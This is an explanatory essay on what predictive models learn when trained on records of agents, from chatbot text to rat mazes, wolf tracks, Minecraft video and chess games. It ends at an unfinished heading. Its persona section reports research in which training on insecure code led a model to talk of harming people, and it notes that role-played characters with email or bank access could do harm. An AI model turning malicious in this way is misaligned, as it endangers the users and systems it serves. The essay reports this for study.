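# What predictive models learn to emulate when their data record non-human agents

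## What does it mean to say that a predictor emulates the agents in its data?

A predictive model is a program that takes the beginning of a recorded sequence and gives a probability to each thing that might come next. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do this with an enormous body of text. In this stage, called pretraining, the only task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. People wrote most of that text with some aim in mind, so predicting the next word well often means predicting what somebody with a particular aim would write. A passage built from these predictions, one after another, can read as if somebody with that aim wrote it.

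Researchers developed the idea of emulation for models trained on human writing. But the same training method can be applied to any sequence, including records of something other than a person writing, such as a chess engine's moves, the track of a radio-collared wolf, the orders reaching a stock exchange, or the output of another AI system. It is much less settled whether a model trained on such records also comes to behave like whatever produced them. The answer depends partly on what "behave like" means.

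### From predictions to actions

A predictor here is any model trained to give probabilities for the next item in recorded sequences. It is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the items so far (for a language model, "tokens", meaning words or parts of words) and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. Training runs the predictor over real sequences and adjusts its internal numbers to lower the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that actually came next. The loss is almost zero when that probability is close to 1 and becomes very large as it approaches 0.

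Suppose somebody watches a rat in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm, and records each run as a string of letters, with F for a step forward and L or R for a turn. After F F, the rat turns left nine times in ten. A predictor that gives L a probability of 0.9 at that point has an average log loss of about 0.33, using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.47. Log loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so no other probability does better here than 0.9.

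The predictor can also generate runs itself. Starting from F F, we draw the next letter at random according to the predictor's probabilities, add it to the string, and repeat. The resulting string is called a rollout. If the letters control the wheels of a toy car in the same maze, the car will usually drive to the food, although nobody trained the predictor to find food and the word "food" appears nowhere in the data.

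That doesn't yet make the car an agent. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a rough working definition of agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of one's actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states, though they note that no definition is well established. A policy is just a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so even a thermostat has one. Learning a policy by predicting a demonstrator's recorded actions is an old engineering technique called behaviour cloning, and the rat predictor has cloned the rat's policy for one junction in one maze.

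To emulate the rat, a predictor must also produce behaviour with the probabilities the rat itself would have, including in situations the record doesn't cover. Suppose the notes also give the direction of the smell of food, and the food moves to the right arm for the first time. A predictor that has only tallied letters would still produce a left turn, while one that has learned the connection between smell and turning would produce a right turn, for something close to the rat's reason. Both could have had the same loss on the original runs, so a low loss on familiar data isn't enough to tell whether a model emulates anything.

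### The law and the things that move under it

Most people now discuss this using vocabulary from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. The essay starts from a mismatch between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and earlier thinking about advanced AI. That thinking had mostly focused on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward, and training strengthens whatever earned the reward. In that setting, the trained policy and the agent are the same thing. GPT-3, however, would continue a story about a smuggler with a workable smuggling plan, then continue the next prompt in the voice of a customs officer, and it showed no sign of preferring that either character succeed.

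janus compared the trained predictor to a law of physics and the characters in its output to things that move under that law. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, though those laws moved the pen. A wrong answer from a character in a rollout is in the same way a fact about that character under that prompt, and another prompt may bring up a character who knows the answer. The predictor is the simulator, in this terminology, and a thing or character that appears in its rollouts is a simulacrum. One rollout can hold several simulacra with opposed aims, and any of them can vanish when the scene changes. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a short formal note on simulation, adds an observer to the scheme: a simulacrum is a likeness that appears to someone, and simulation succeeds when the likeness does appear. That will matter more for wolves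 than for smugglers, since people are practised judges of whether a smuggler rings true.

janus argues that the law has no aims of its own because of how training works. The predictor generates no rollouts during training. Each prediction is scored against the real next item and has no effect on what comes afterwards, because the next input also comes from the real sequence. Training therefore puts no pressure on the predictor to steer text toward passages that are easier to predict, which an agent that wanted to predict well would be expected to do. This argument is about incentives, so it doesn't show what a particular network has learned internally, and janus stated it for the ideal case in which training produces only a predictor.

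The same picture leads to the view, which janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis, that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any level of competence up to the model's own limit. Philosophers of AI had already defended an orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If agents are also predictable in principle, then a good enough predictor can predict, and therefore produce, the behaviour of any of them. The upper limit exists because a model can't work out a move that is beyond its abilities. There is no lower limit, because getting better at prediction never stops a model from predicting an incompetent agent, or something that isn't an agent at all, such as the weather.

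The thesis concerns what a predictor *can* simulate. It doesn't settle which agents will appear in practice, because that depends on the data and on conditioning, which means fixing part of the input so that the model predicts only what fits it. The thesis also assumes that the predictor is good enough to have captured the agent, but a real one may have captured only a few of the agent's habits.

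janus's thesis applies to any type of data because it defines simulators by their training objective. The essay names pixels and game states alongside text and code, though nearly all its examples are text. It also leaves open a question that bears directly on non-human records, which is whether a model trained only to predict sequences from agents built to maximise a reward would end up the same as one trained on the reward directly.

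Critics have objected to the word "simulator". *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online companion piece to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that efficient reasoning about a complicated event seldom looks like re-enacting it internally step by step. Even where re-enactment is the best method, predicting a thing doesn't usually turn the predictor into that thing, just as a detective who can predict a burglar doesn't become one. On this view, the friendly character in a chatbot is a mask over something not very human-like.

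The objection may well be right about the model's inner workings, and the log loss can't help decide because it compares only outputs. But while the detective keeps the predictions in a notebook, a rollout carries out each predicted act as soon as the model produces it. The kind of computation that produced the letter L makes little difference to the toy car or the person who receives the output. The inner workings do matter in unfamiliar situations, because two models that agree on every recorded case can differ on a new one, and saying that a model emulates an agent is a claim about new cases too.

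### Inferring who is behind the record

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that which character a predictor produces depends on what the text so far indicates about its author. Writers have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write text to carry it out. The training data contain only the text, but a model that represents roughly what the author of an opening believes and wants will predict the rest better. Andreas claimed that current models sometimes form such representations, which then shape the words they generate. To demonstrate this on a small scale, Andreas generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. No article was labeled with its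 author's type. After training a small network on the articles, Andreas used a linear classifier to identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth item, with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for one type made it produce statements of that type 89% of the time.

A toy encyclopedia is an easy test of the theory, because the author's type is the only thing in it worth inferring. Andreas's closest real example was a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The value of a single unit in the network could be used to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the generated reviews were positive or negative. This falls far short of a full set of beliefs and desires,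 and Andreas described the evidence as covering narrow slices of an author's state.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, have since put the idea into one equation. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the speaker's state, meaning their emotions, goals, beliefs and so on. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

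The speaker's state is a latent variable, a quantity absent from the data that helps explain them. The probability of the next turn is an average over every speaker who might have produced the conversation so far, weighted by how well each one fits it. Lowering the log loss pushes the model toward this probability, and keeping track of the speaker's state is one good way to get there. Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with versions of the same models further trained as assistants, on five collections of dialogue. The pretrained models assigned real human turns about the same probability as their own samples, as a model that matches the human distribution should. The assistant versions assigned their own output far higher probability than anything people had written. The pretrained models' near-parity doesn't prove that they represent an inferred speaker, but it is hard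 to see how a model that ignored differences between speakers would achieve it across such varied material.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. The reviews had never been public, and the model saw them one at a time, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 also identified non-human authors, naming the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This differs from what Andreas described, because the researchers asked outright who the author was, and success depended heavily on how much of that person's writing was probably in the model's training data. For authors Opus 5.5 rated as unknown to it, accuracy fell below 2%. The models were therefore recognizing familiar authors more than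 making inferences about unfamiliar ones. The results do rule out the old worry that text alone carries too little trace of whoever produced it.

The equation implies that a predictor need not settle on one character, which the everyday comparison to an actor in a role tends to hide. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed describing a chatbot as role-playing a character, so that people can say the character "believes" or "wants" things without attributing beliefs or wants to the network. They added that an actor knows the part in advance, whereas a language model holds a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation continues. They illustrated this with twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and has it reveal the answer, then regenerates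 that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues held that the simulator has no agency, not even a simulated kind, but warned that a role-played character with access to email or a bank account can do real harm. They wrote about raw pretrained models and were unsure how far their account would apply after further training.

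In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic addressed that further training with their persona selection model, crediting Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others with the underlying ideas. They claim that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, characters with traits and aims, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems (real or invented) in its data. Post-training, the later stage that produces a usable assistant, then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the Assistant writes code with hidden security holes, that is evidence that it is malicious, so a model trained only on such code may start to talk of harming people. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same code no longer implies malice, and the wider bad behaviour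 goes away. Marks and colleagues were explaining results that others had already published, which is weaker support than a successful prediction, but the contrast would be hard to explain if models merely copied outputs. They leave open whether personas account for all of a model's agency.

Some of these personas are already non-human. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped how three language models internally represent 275 roles, including some non-human characters. But a language model learns to portray a talking wolf from people's stories about wolves, whereas a wolf's recorded track is a different kind of evidence because it has no human author. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker and, together with the situation, predict what the speaker does. This definition might also apply to animals, with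 "journeys by one animal" replacing "documents from one speaker". However, a model that learns to predict what an animal does may not learn to act like the animal.

### Why text is a special case

In Andreas's account, an utterance is an action that an author takes to carry out an intention. The tokens in the training data are therefore the recorded agent's own actions, in the same form as the model's output. Byrnes (2025) explains in *Foom & Doom 2* why this is odd. Pretraining turns an observation, that the next letter is "a", into a behaviour, outputting "a" in that context. Human brains can't do this directly. Watching someone else lets a person predict sights and sounds, but moving requires commands to their own muscles, and there is no simple translation between the two. Byrnes cites an illustration from Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who show a frame from a film and ask what actions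 the people in it are performing, which is not explicit in the pixels.

The toy car worked because the observer's letters happened to stand for turns. If a camera over the maze replaced the notebook, the predictor would generate more film, in which a plausible rat runs to plausible food, and nothing in its output could be connected to the wheels. Chess moves and words, like the observer's letters, record actions, whereas a wolf's position every few hours shows only where its actions took it, and a share price results from the combined actions of thousands of traders. To predict such records well, a model may still have to track what some agent is trying to achieve. Can it then act as that agent would, or only predict where the agent will end up?

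## When does a record contain enough for an agent to be learned from it?

Whether a predictor can act as a recorded agent would, or only forecast where the agent will end up, depends first on what the record contains. Some records log each action along with what the agent could perceive when it acted. A chess database comes close to this ideal, because the moves so far determine the board and both players can see it. Other records show movement from the outside, such as a film of a rat or the track from a wolf's collar. Aggregate traces, such as a share price or a city's electricity load, combine the acts of many agents into one number.

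A rollout from an action log is a string of actions, and a machine with the same controls can carry them out. A rollout from a film is only more film, and any agent in it is part of the picture. With a collar track, the rollout is a list of further positions. A rollout from an aggregate trace is more of the curve, and no point on the curve is anybody's decision. If the load jumps by two kilowatts, one household may have switched on a kettle or twenty may have turned on their lights, and the record is the same either way. (A large group sometimes reacts to prices almost as a single agent would, but then the thing to emulate is the group.)

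Engineers who train robots by demonstration make a similar distinction. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, separate demonstrations that pair each state with an action from those that contain only states. If a person teaches a robot by moving its arm by hand, the robot can record both the angles of its joints (the state) and the torques on them (the action). A video of a person doing the same job doesn't record torques. These pairs make learning much simpler, but they require the demonstrator and learner to have the same controls and respond to them in the same way, so a slow robot can't get a fast robot's results by copying its commands.

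An action log can also fail by leaving out what the agent perceived. Suppose an experimenter puts food in the left or right arm of a maze at random, and a rat follows the smell nine times in ten. A predictor whose input includes the direction of the smell can reach an average log loss of 0.33. A predictor given only the turns can't do better than 0.69, the loss for a coin flip, and the rats in its rollouts turn left or right at random.

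### Telling an aim from a habit

Even a complete log can leave open what sort of agent made it. If a rat has turned left on every recorded run, and the food has always been on the left, "turn left" and "seek food" fit the record equally well. An ideal predictor would keep both in play and weigh them:

p(a | h) = Σᵢ p(i | h) πᵢ(a | h).

Here h is the history so far, a is the next action, i runs over the candidate agents, and πᵢ is candidate i's policy. Kang and colleagues used the same equation for a speaker's hidden state, but with a continuous range instead of a list of candidates. The weights p(i | h) come from Bayes' rule. Each time the agent acts, the predictor multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that πᵢ gave the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

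Say that both candidates start with a weight of 0.5 and both give a left turn a probability of 0.95 while the food is on the left. Each run then multiplies both weights by 0.95, and rescaling puts them back at 0.5. A thousand more runs would change nothing. Then the experimenter moves the food to the right, and the rat goes right. This had a probability of 0.9 under the aim (slightly lower than before, since the rat has never entered that arm) and 0.05 under the habit. The aim's new weight is

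(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

Before that run, the predictor gave a right turn a probability of 0.475. Now, if the food stays on the right, the predictor gives a right turn 0.86. A thousand uninformative runs couldn't have produced that change. The result doesn't depend heavily on the equal starting weights, because a few informative runs can make up for a low one. If the aim's weight had started at 0.01, one such run would have raised it to 0.15, two to 0.77 and three to 0.98.

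A real neural network has no explicit list of candidates, but training puts it under the same pressure. On a run where the food has moved and the rat follows it, a network that has learned only the habit has a log loss of about 3.0, against 0.1 for one that has learned the aim. If the food moves in one run out of a thousand, learning the aim lowers the average loss by only about 0.003 per run, which is very weak pressure. If the food never moves, learning the aim doesn't lower the loss at all. So a predictor needs to represent an aim only where the data distinguish it from a habit, and even an enormous record may contain no such cases.

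*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) presents a practical method related to the formula. It trains one imitation policy for each goal an agent might have, then checks which policy best matches the opening of a new trajectory. In the paper's example, a person leaves home for either a shop to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. When the person sets off east, a program that assumes only efficient travel can't distinguish between the two destinations, while a program that has learned the habit infers the workplace. On small grid mazes with similarly biased routes, the method identified goals almost perfectly, while a rival that assumed optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. Habits can therefore help to reveal an aim, provided that the record contains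 the same agent pursuing several aims. Elhadad and colleagues also supplied the list of goals and labelled the training trajectories by goal, which nobody can do for most records of animals.

The weights in the formula should change only in response to what the recorded agent does. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) uses such a mixture to choose actions and treats the program's own past actions as interventions, so they don't count as evidence about which candidate is correct. An ordinary predictor does count its own actions as evidence during a rollout, which can lead it to favor the wrong candidate.

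### Is there an agent there at all?

The list of candidates can also include things that aren't agents, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a test. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people can explain a system either mechanically or by treating it as having beliefs and goals. We explain a falling stone mechanically because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. We explain a go-playing program by its goal of winning because that is far shorter than listing its internal weights.

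In their scheme a device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best available actions towards it. If M_d is the average probability that the candidate devices give to an observed trajectory, and M_g the average for the candidate agents, then with equal priors

P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices picked each move from the previous move and the contents of the cell in front, which allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agents each wanted one of the balloons. A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device. So was one that turned whenever it met a wall, though an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon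 had a total log loss of 11.3 under the agent description and 18.2 under the device description, which makes the odds nearly a thousand to one in favour of an agent. Another took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away and was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there even by an inefficient route was good evidence that the triangle was trying to.

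These scores are log losses, the quantity a predictor is trained to minimize, so the test also roughly indicates when representing a goal would help a predictor. But the result depends on which agents and devices are compared. One triangle headed for a balloon, then changed course for another. Modelling it as an agent that could switch goals gave a loss of 30.3, against 64.5 for modelling it as a device. When the agent had to keep one goal, the loss was 92.1, so the device explained the path better. A predictor that can't represent a change of goal might likewise treat an animal that switches goals as a mechanical device.

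*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this test. First, if a system makes only one either-or choice, a description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten. Second, the test considers only what the system did, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might pass for an agent with the goal of stopping the flow. Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent when it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition the rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

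In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is an agent in this sense will start choosing left in order to end up on the right.

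Changing the ice is a stricter test than moving the food, which only separates seeking food from a habit of turning left. A mouse that simply heads towards the smell of cheese would follow it from one side to the other, but would still choose to go right on the new ice. Changing the ice therefore separates following a smell from working out what one's actions will cause. Marks and colleagues' working definition of agency requires reasoning about consequences, and a predictor would not need to learn that reasoning unless the record contained something like the change in the ice.

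The definition has the odd result that a thermostat isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed world while the finished policy, with its weights frozen, generally doesn't. A trained predictor is also frozen, so it could reproduce a mouse's adjustment to new ice only if its input showed the change and it had learned in training how mice respond to such changes.

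A larger difficulty for anyone working from records is that the test needs experiments. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find the agents in a system from data about what happens when somebody intervenes on its parts. Someone with ten years of wolf tracks can't go back and intervene, and can at best use natural changes, such as a flood or a movement of prey, that happened while the wolves wore collars. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead defines a test of whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden world, regardless of how the machine came to exist. This avoids having to consider the thermostat's designers, but it requires access to internal states, which a record of behaviour doesn't contain.

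### What behaviour alone can't settle

Even if the record were perfect and the predictor knew what the rat would do in every possible situation, we couldn't work out what the rat wants from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits an agent into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. We observe only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. A rat that goes to food could therefore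 want food and be good at getting it, but it could equally hate food and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would serve it best, or want nothing at all.

No further observation can distinguish these stories, because they all predict the same act in every situation. The earlier choice was different because the aim and the habit predicted different turns once the food moved.

Preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't rule out the hypothesis that a food-seeking rat hates food and plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann found this when they measured a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Take a planner that always chooses the largest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does anyway and 0 for everything else. This pair explains nothing, but describing it takes hardly more space than describing the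 policy itself, and no hypothesis that yields the policy can be much shorter than that. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no length, so the sensible account of an agent always has an opposite of about equal length. (The result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.) To choose between the hypotheses, we need assumptions about how rational the agent is that don't come from observing it.

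If all the hypotheses predict the same acts, a predictor can emulate the rat in the narrow sense, by producing those acts, without choosing between them. The choice matters when somebody wants more than a copy, such as a system that gets the rat what it wants faster than the rat could, or a forecast of what the rat would do if it were cleverer. The result also shows that the test in *Agents and Devices* depends on the assumption that agents usually choose a best action, which rules out from the start a rat that hates food but is bad at avoiding it. That assumption seems reasonable for a hungry rat, but much less so for an opponent that deliberately hides its aims.

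### Getting from watching to doing

Most records of agents do not include actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a review of models that learn to predict their surroundings, notes that video frames show what happened but often not which action caused it. One solution is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that caused a change from the situation before and after it.

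*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) applied this to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. The researchers hired people to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse input. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this data, and it correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in play it hadn't seen. They then used its predictions to label the players' actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second model on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

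Few labelled hours were enough because the inverse model uses later frames as well as earlier ones. If the following frames show the player's character in the air, the player pressed the jump key, whatever the reason. A behaviour-cloning model gets only the past, so it has to infer what the player intends. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data. The behaviour-cloned model could chop down trees, turn logs into planks, swim and hunt, but it made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. With further training by reinforcement learning, it went on to make diamond tools. This is strong evidence that a working policy can be learned from video, though the setting was unusually convenient because every Minecraft player on a computer uses much the same keys. A few hired players could therefore provide the data needed to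 label everyone else's videos, but people can't provide equivalent data for a wolf.

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) tried to do without labelled actions altogether. They trained *Genie* on 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games. During training, one part of the system compares the frames so far with the next frame and summarises the difference as one of only eight codes. Another part then predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so training favours codes that capture the most important information missing from the earlier frames, which in a platform game is mostly what the player did. These codes are called latent actions. After training, a user chooses a code at each step and the model draws the next frame. A code has the same kind of effect in different scenes, but users have to discover that effect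 by trying it, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller.

Genie therefore learned a set of actions and how the game world responds to them, but not how players choose among them. In its rollouts, a character jumps when the user picks the code for jumping, regardless of why the recorded players jumped. To model the players, somebody has to train another model to predict which code a player would choose in each situation, and then match the codes to real controls. Bruce and colleagues showed that their codes could help to recover policies from unlabelled videos of other simulated environments.

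Latent actions are also harder to separate from other changes outside video games. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained on ordinary online video, where people dance, cars drive into view and the person holding the camera moves too. They write the next state as a function of the past states and a latent variable z, which covers everything the past doesn't determine, including both agents' choices and wind moving the leaves. If z can hold too much information, it may store the whole next frame, but if it can hold too little, it loses the actions. A small set of codes like Genie's did poorly on this video, while lists of 128 continuous numbers, with their information limited by added noise or a penalty, could represent a man walking into a room. Garrido and colleagues could then transfer that entrance to a different video.

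That result is impressive, but transferring an entrance from one video to another doesn't show that the latent action captures someone's decision to enter. The people and things in these videos don't share a body type, so the latent actions mostly described changes at a particular place in the picture. *OnlyAct* (2026) defines an action as the change between two frames that the agent or the camera causes, a definition that doesn't require anyone to intend the change. *CLAW* (2026) likewise infers continuous latent actions from video without action labels. In all this work, the latent action explains a change that has already happened, whereas a policy has to choose the action beforehand.

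A small amount of labelled data helps a great deal with the last step. In *Imitation from Heterogeneous Demonstrations using Grounded Latent-Action World Models*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) had 100 labelled demonstrations for each task from the target robot arm, and 400 unlabelled ones, including some from a simulated gripper with no arm attached. They trained their model to give two actions the same code if they had the same effect on the surroundings, whichever machine performed them. The labelled demonstrations then tied the codes to the arm's real commands. Task success improved by an average of 48% over the comparison methods. Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller to translate known robot commands into their model's latent actions. The model could then plan movements almost as well as models trained on labelled robot data.

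*Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a video of one robot arm, infers the state that the demonstration is heading towards, and has a different arm plan its own way there, without recovering the demonstrator's actions. This suits cases where the learner's body is nothing like the demonstrator's. The method emulates less of the agent, because it keeps the state the demonstrator reached but not how it got there. It also assumes that the demonstrator wanted to reach that state. We know from Armstrong and Mindermann that this assumption can't come from the video.

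When the log contains actions, one model can learn both the world and the player. *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft model trained on about 500,000 sessions of *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game, totaling more than seven years of play. The researchers turned each frame into 540 tokens and each reading of the player's controller into 16, alternated the two in one long sequence, and trained a network with 1.6 billion parameters to predict the next token, as language models are trained to do with text. A user can supply the controller tokens and have the model generate the resulting frames, or let it generate both, so that it simulates the player as well as the game. The model generated consistent play for up to two minutes, and Microsoft's *WHAM* page now offers a version that people can play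 in real time.

It is harder to say how much of a player the model has learned. The largest model's input covers one second of play, so it has very little history to infer who is playing or what they have planned. Kanervisto and colleagues tested whether the model's actions were as varied as those of human players. This is a fair test of the whole distribution, but it doesn't show that any single generated player keeps to an aim for longer than a second, except where the aim is visible on the screen.

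### Does the trick depend on text?

Byrnes's point that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour can now be applied to each kind of record. *Foom & Doom 2* contrasts pretraining with a person seeing Ahmed stand in a queue. The observer learns something about Ahmed's goals, and that people who stand there get ice cream, but won't want to queue unless they already like ice cream or want to fit in. A pretrained language model copies without any desire to, but Byrnes argues that people imitate because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

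Byrnes made this argument about text, but the same mechanism can work without words or human authors. The recorded items have to be acts, and the model's output has to go to something that can perform them.

Aggregate traces don't meet this condition. A predictor can learn from past load that tomorrow's peak will be 31 gigawatts, but "31 gigawatts" isn't an action any household takes. Similarly, a trader who receives a price forecast still has to decide whether to buy. The forecast may be very useful to an agent with its own aims, but that agent is in the same position as the person watching Ahmed.

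Whether a record of movement is enough depends on whether the movement can be translated into commands for the learner, since Byrnes is right that a film of an act is not a command to perform it. The Minecraft work shows that this translation can require little labelled data when demonstrator and learner share their controls: fewer than 2,000 labelled hours made 70,000 unlabelled hours usable, and after that the training was ordinary imitation. *Demo-JEPA* is closer to Byrnes's picture of a human observer, because the learner infers the demonstrator's goal and uses its own knowledge to reach it, although its designers built it to adopt that goal. A wolf's track could even serve as a list of commands if the output went to a robot that accepts coordinates. The robot would then walk a plausible route for a wolf, whether or not the model had learned anything about why wolves take such routes.

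Action logs fully meet the condition. A chess engine's moves are recorded in the same format as a club player's, and the same training on either record produces a model that plays chess. The records don't include the player's strength, so a model has to infer it from the moves.

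## What does a model trained on chess games learn about the players?

Chess is probably the cleanest test of whether a predictor learns anything about the agents behind its data. A game record lists every move, and both players can see the whole board. The record contains no prose, so a model can't learn about the players from what people have written about them. Skill is also easy to measure. Elo ratings, calculated from a player's results, range from about 500 for weak players to about 3000 for the strongest humans, and researchers can score each move with a chess engine far stronger than any human player.

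The recorded agents are mostly people, except at the highest ratings. Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free chess website. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) checked the Lichess accounts and removed those that the site labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts made up almost none of the data for ordinary club players, but between 12% and 42% of the data for players rated 2800 to 2900, and between 76% and 98% above 3000. Without this filter, a model asked to predict a 3000-rated player would mostly emulate chess engines.

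### Finding a player's strength inside a network

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games written out as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models had 25 and 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They started with no knowledge of the rules and were trained only to predict the next character. The larger model learned to produce legal moves 99.8% of the time, and it won most of its games against the engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 Elo. All 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't just repeating memorized games.

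To find out what the models had learned, Karvonen used linear probes. Each layer of the network turns the game so far into a list of 512 numbers, its activations. A probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the researcher fits the weights on games with known answers to a question such as which piece stands on e4. A weighted sum is too simple to compute a position from a list of moves, so if a probe does much better on a trained network than on an untrained one, the trained network has already computed most of the position. On new games, the best probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for probes on networks with random weights.

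The same method works for facts that never appear on the board. The training text didn't include the players' ratings, but Karvonen had them and fitted a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 in the middle of a game. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller one. It was right about 70% of the time for untrained networks, so training the network accounts for roughly 20 percentage points of the accuracy. Karvonen deliberately chose two groups with ratings that were far apart. When a probe estimated exact ratings instead, its average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. That gap is less impressive because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900.

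A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. To test whether the larger model used its information about player skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. This gave a "skill vector" of 512 numbers. Karvonen then added a scaled copy of this vector to the activations at several layers while the model played Stockfish. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3% (counting a draw as half a win), while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

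According to Karvonen, the gain was larger because 20 random moves look like the play of very weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low skill. In terms of the weighted mixture of candidate agents, the random moves had shifted nearly all the weight to weak players, and the model continued the game as they would. The vector shifted some of the weight back to stronger players. The model could therefore play much better than it did. Its weak play was poor evidence of its ability, just as the student's failure in janus's example is poor evidence about the laws of physics.

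The random boards also work a little like moving the rat's food. Few recorded games pass through such positions, so familiar sequences of moves are of little use there. With the vector, the model still scored 43% of the points, so it must have learned something about good play that carries over to new situations. But it need not have learned to represent the aim of winning. Nearly all the recorded players were trying to win, so the data rarely separate that aim from the habits it produces.

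### The novice and what the novice misses

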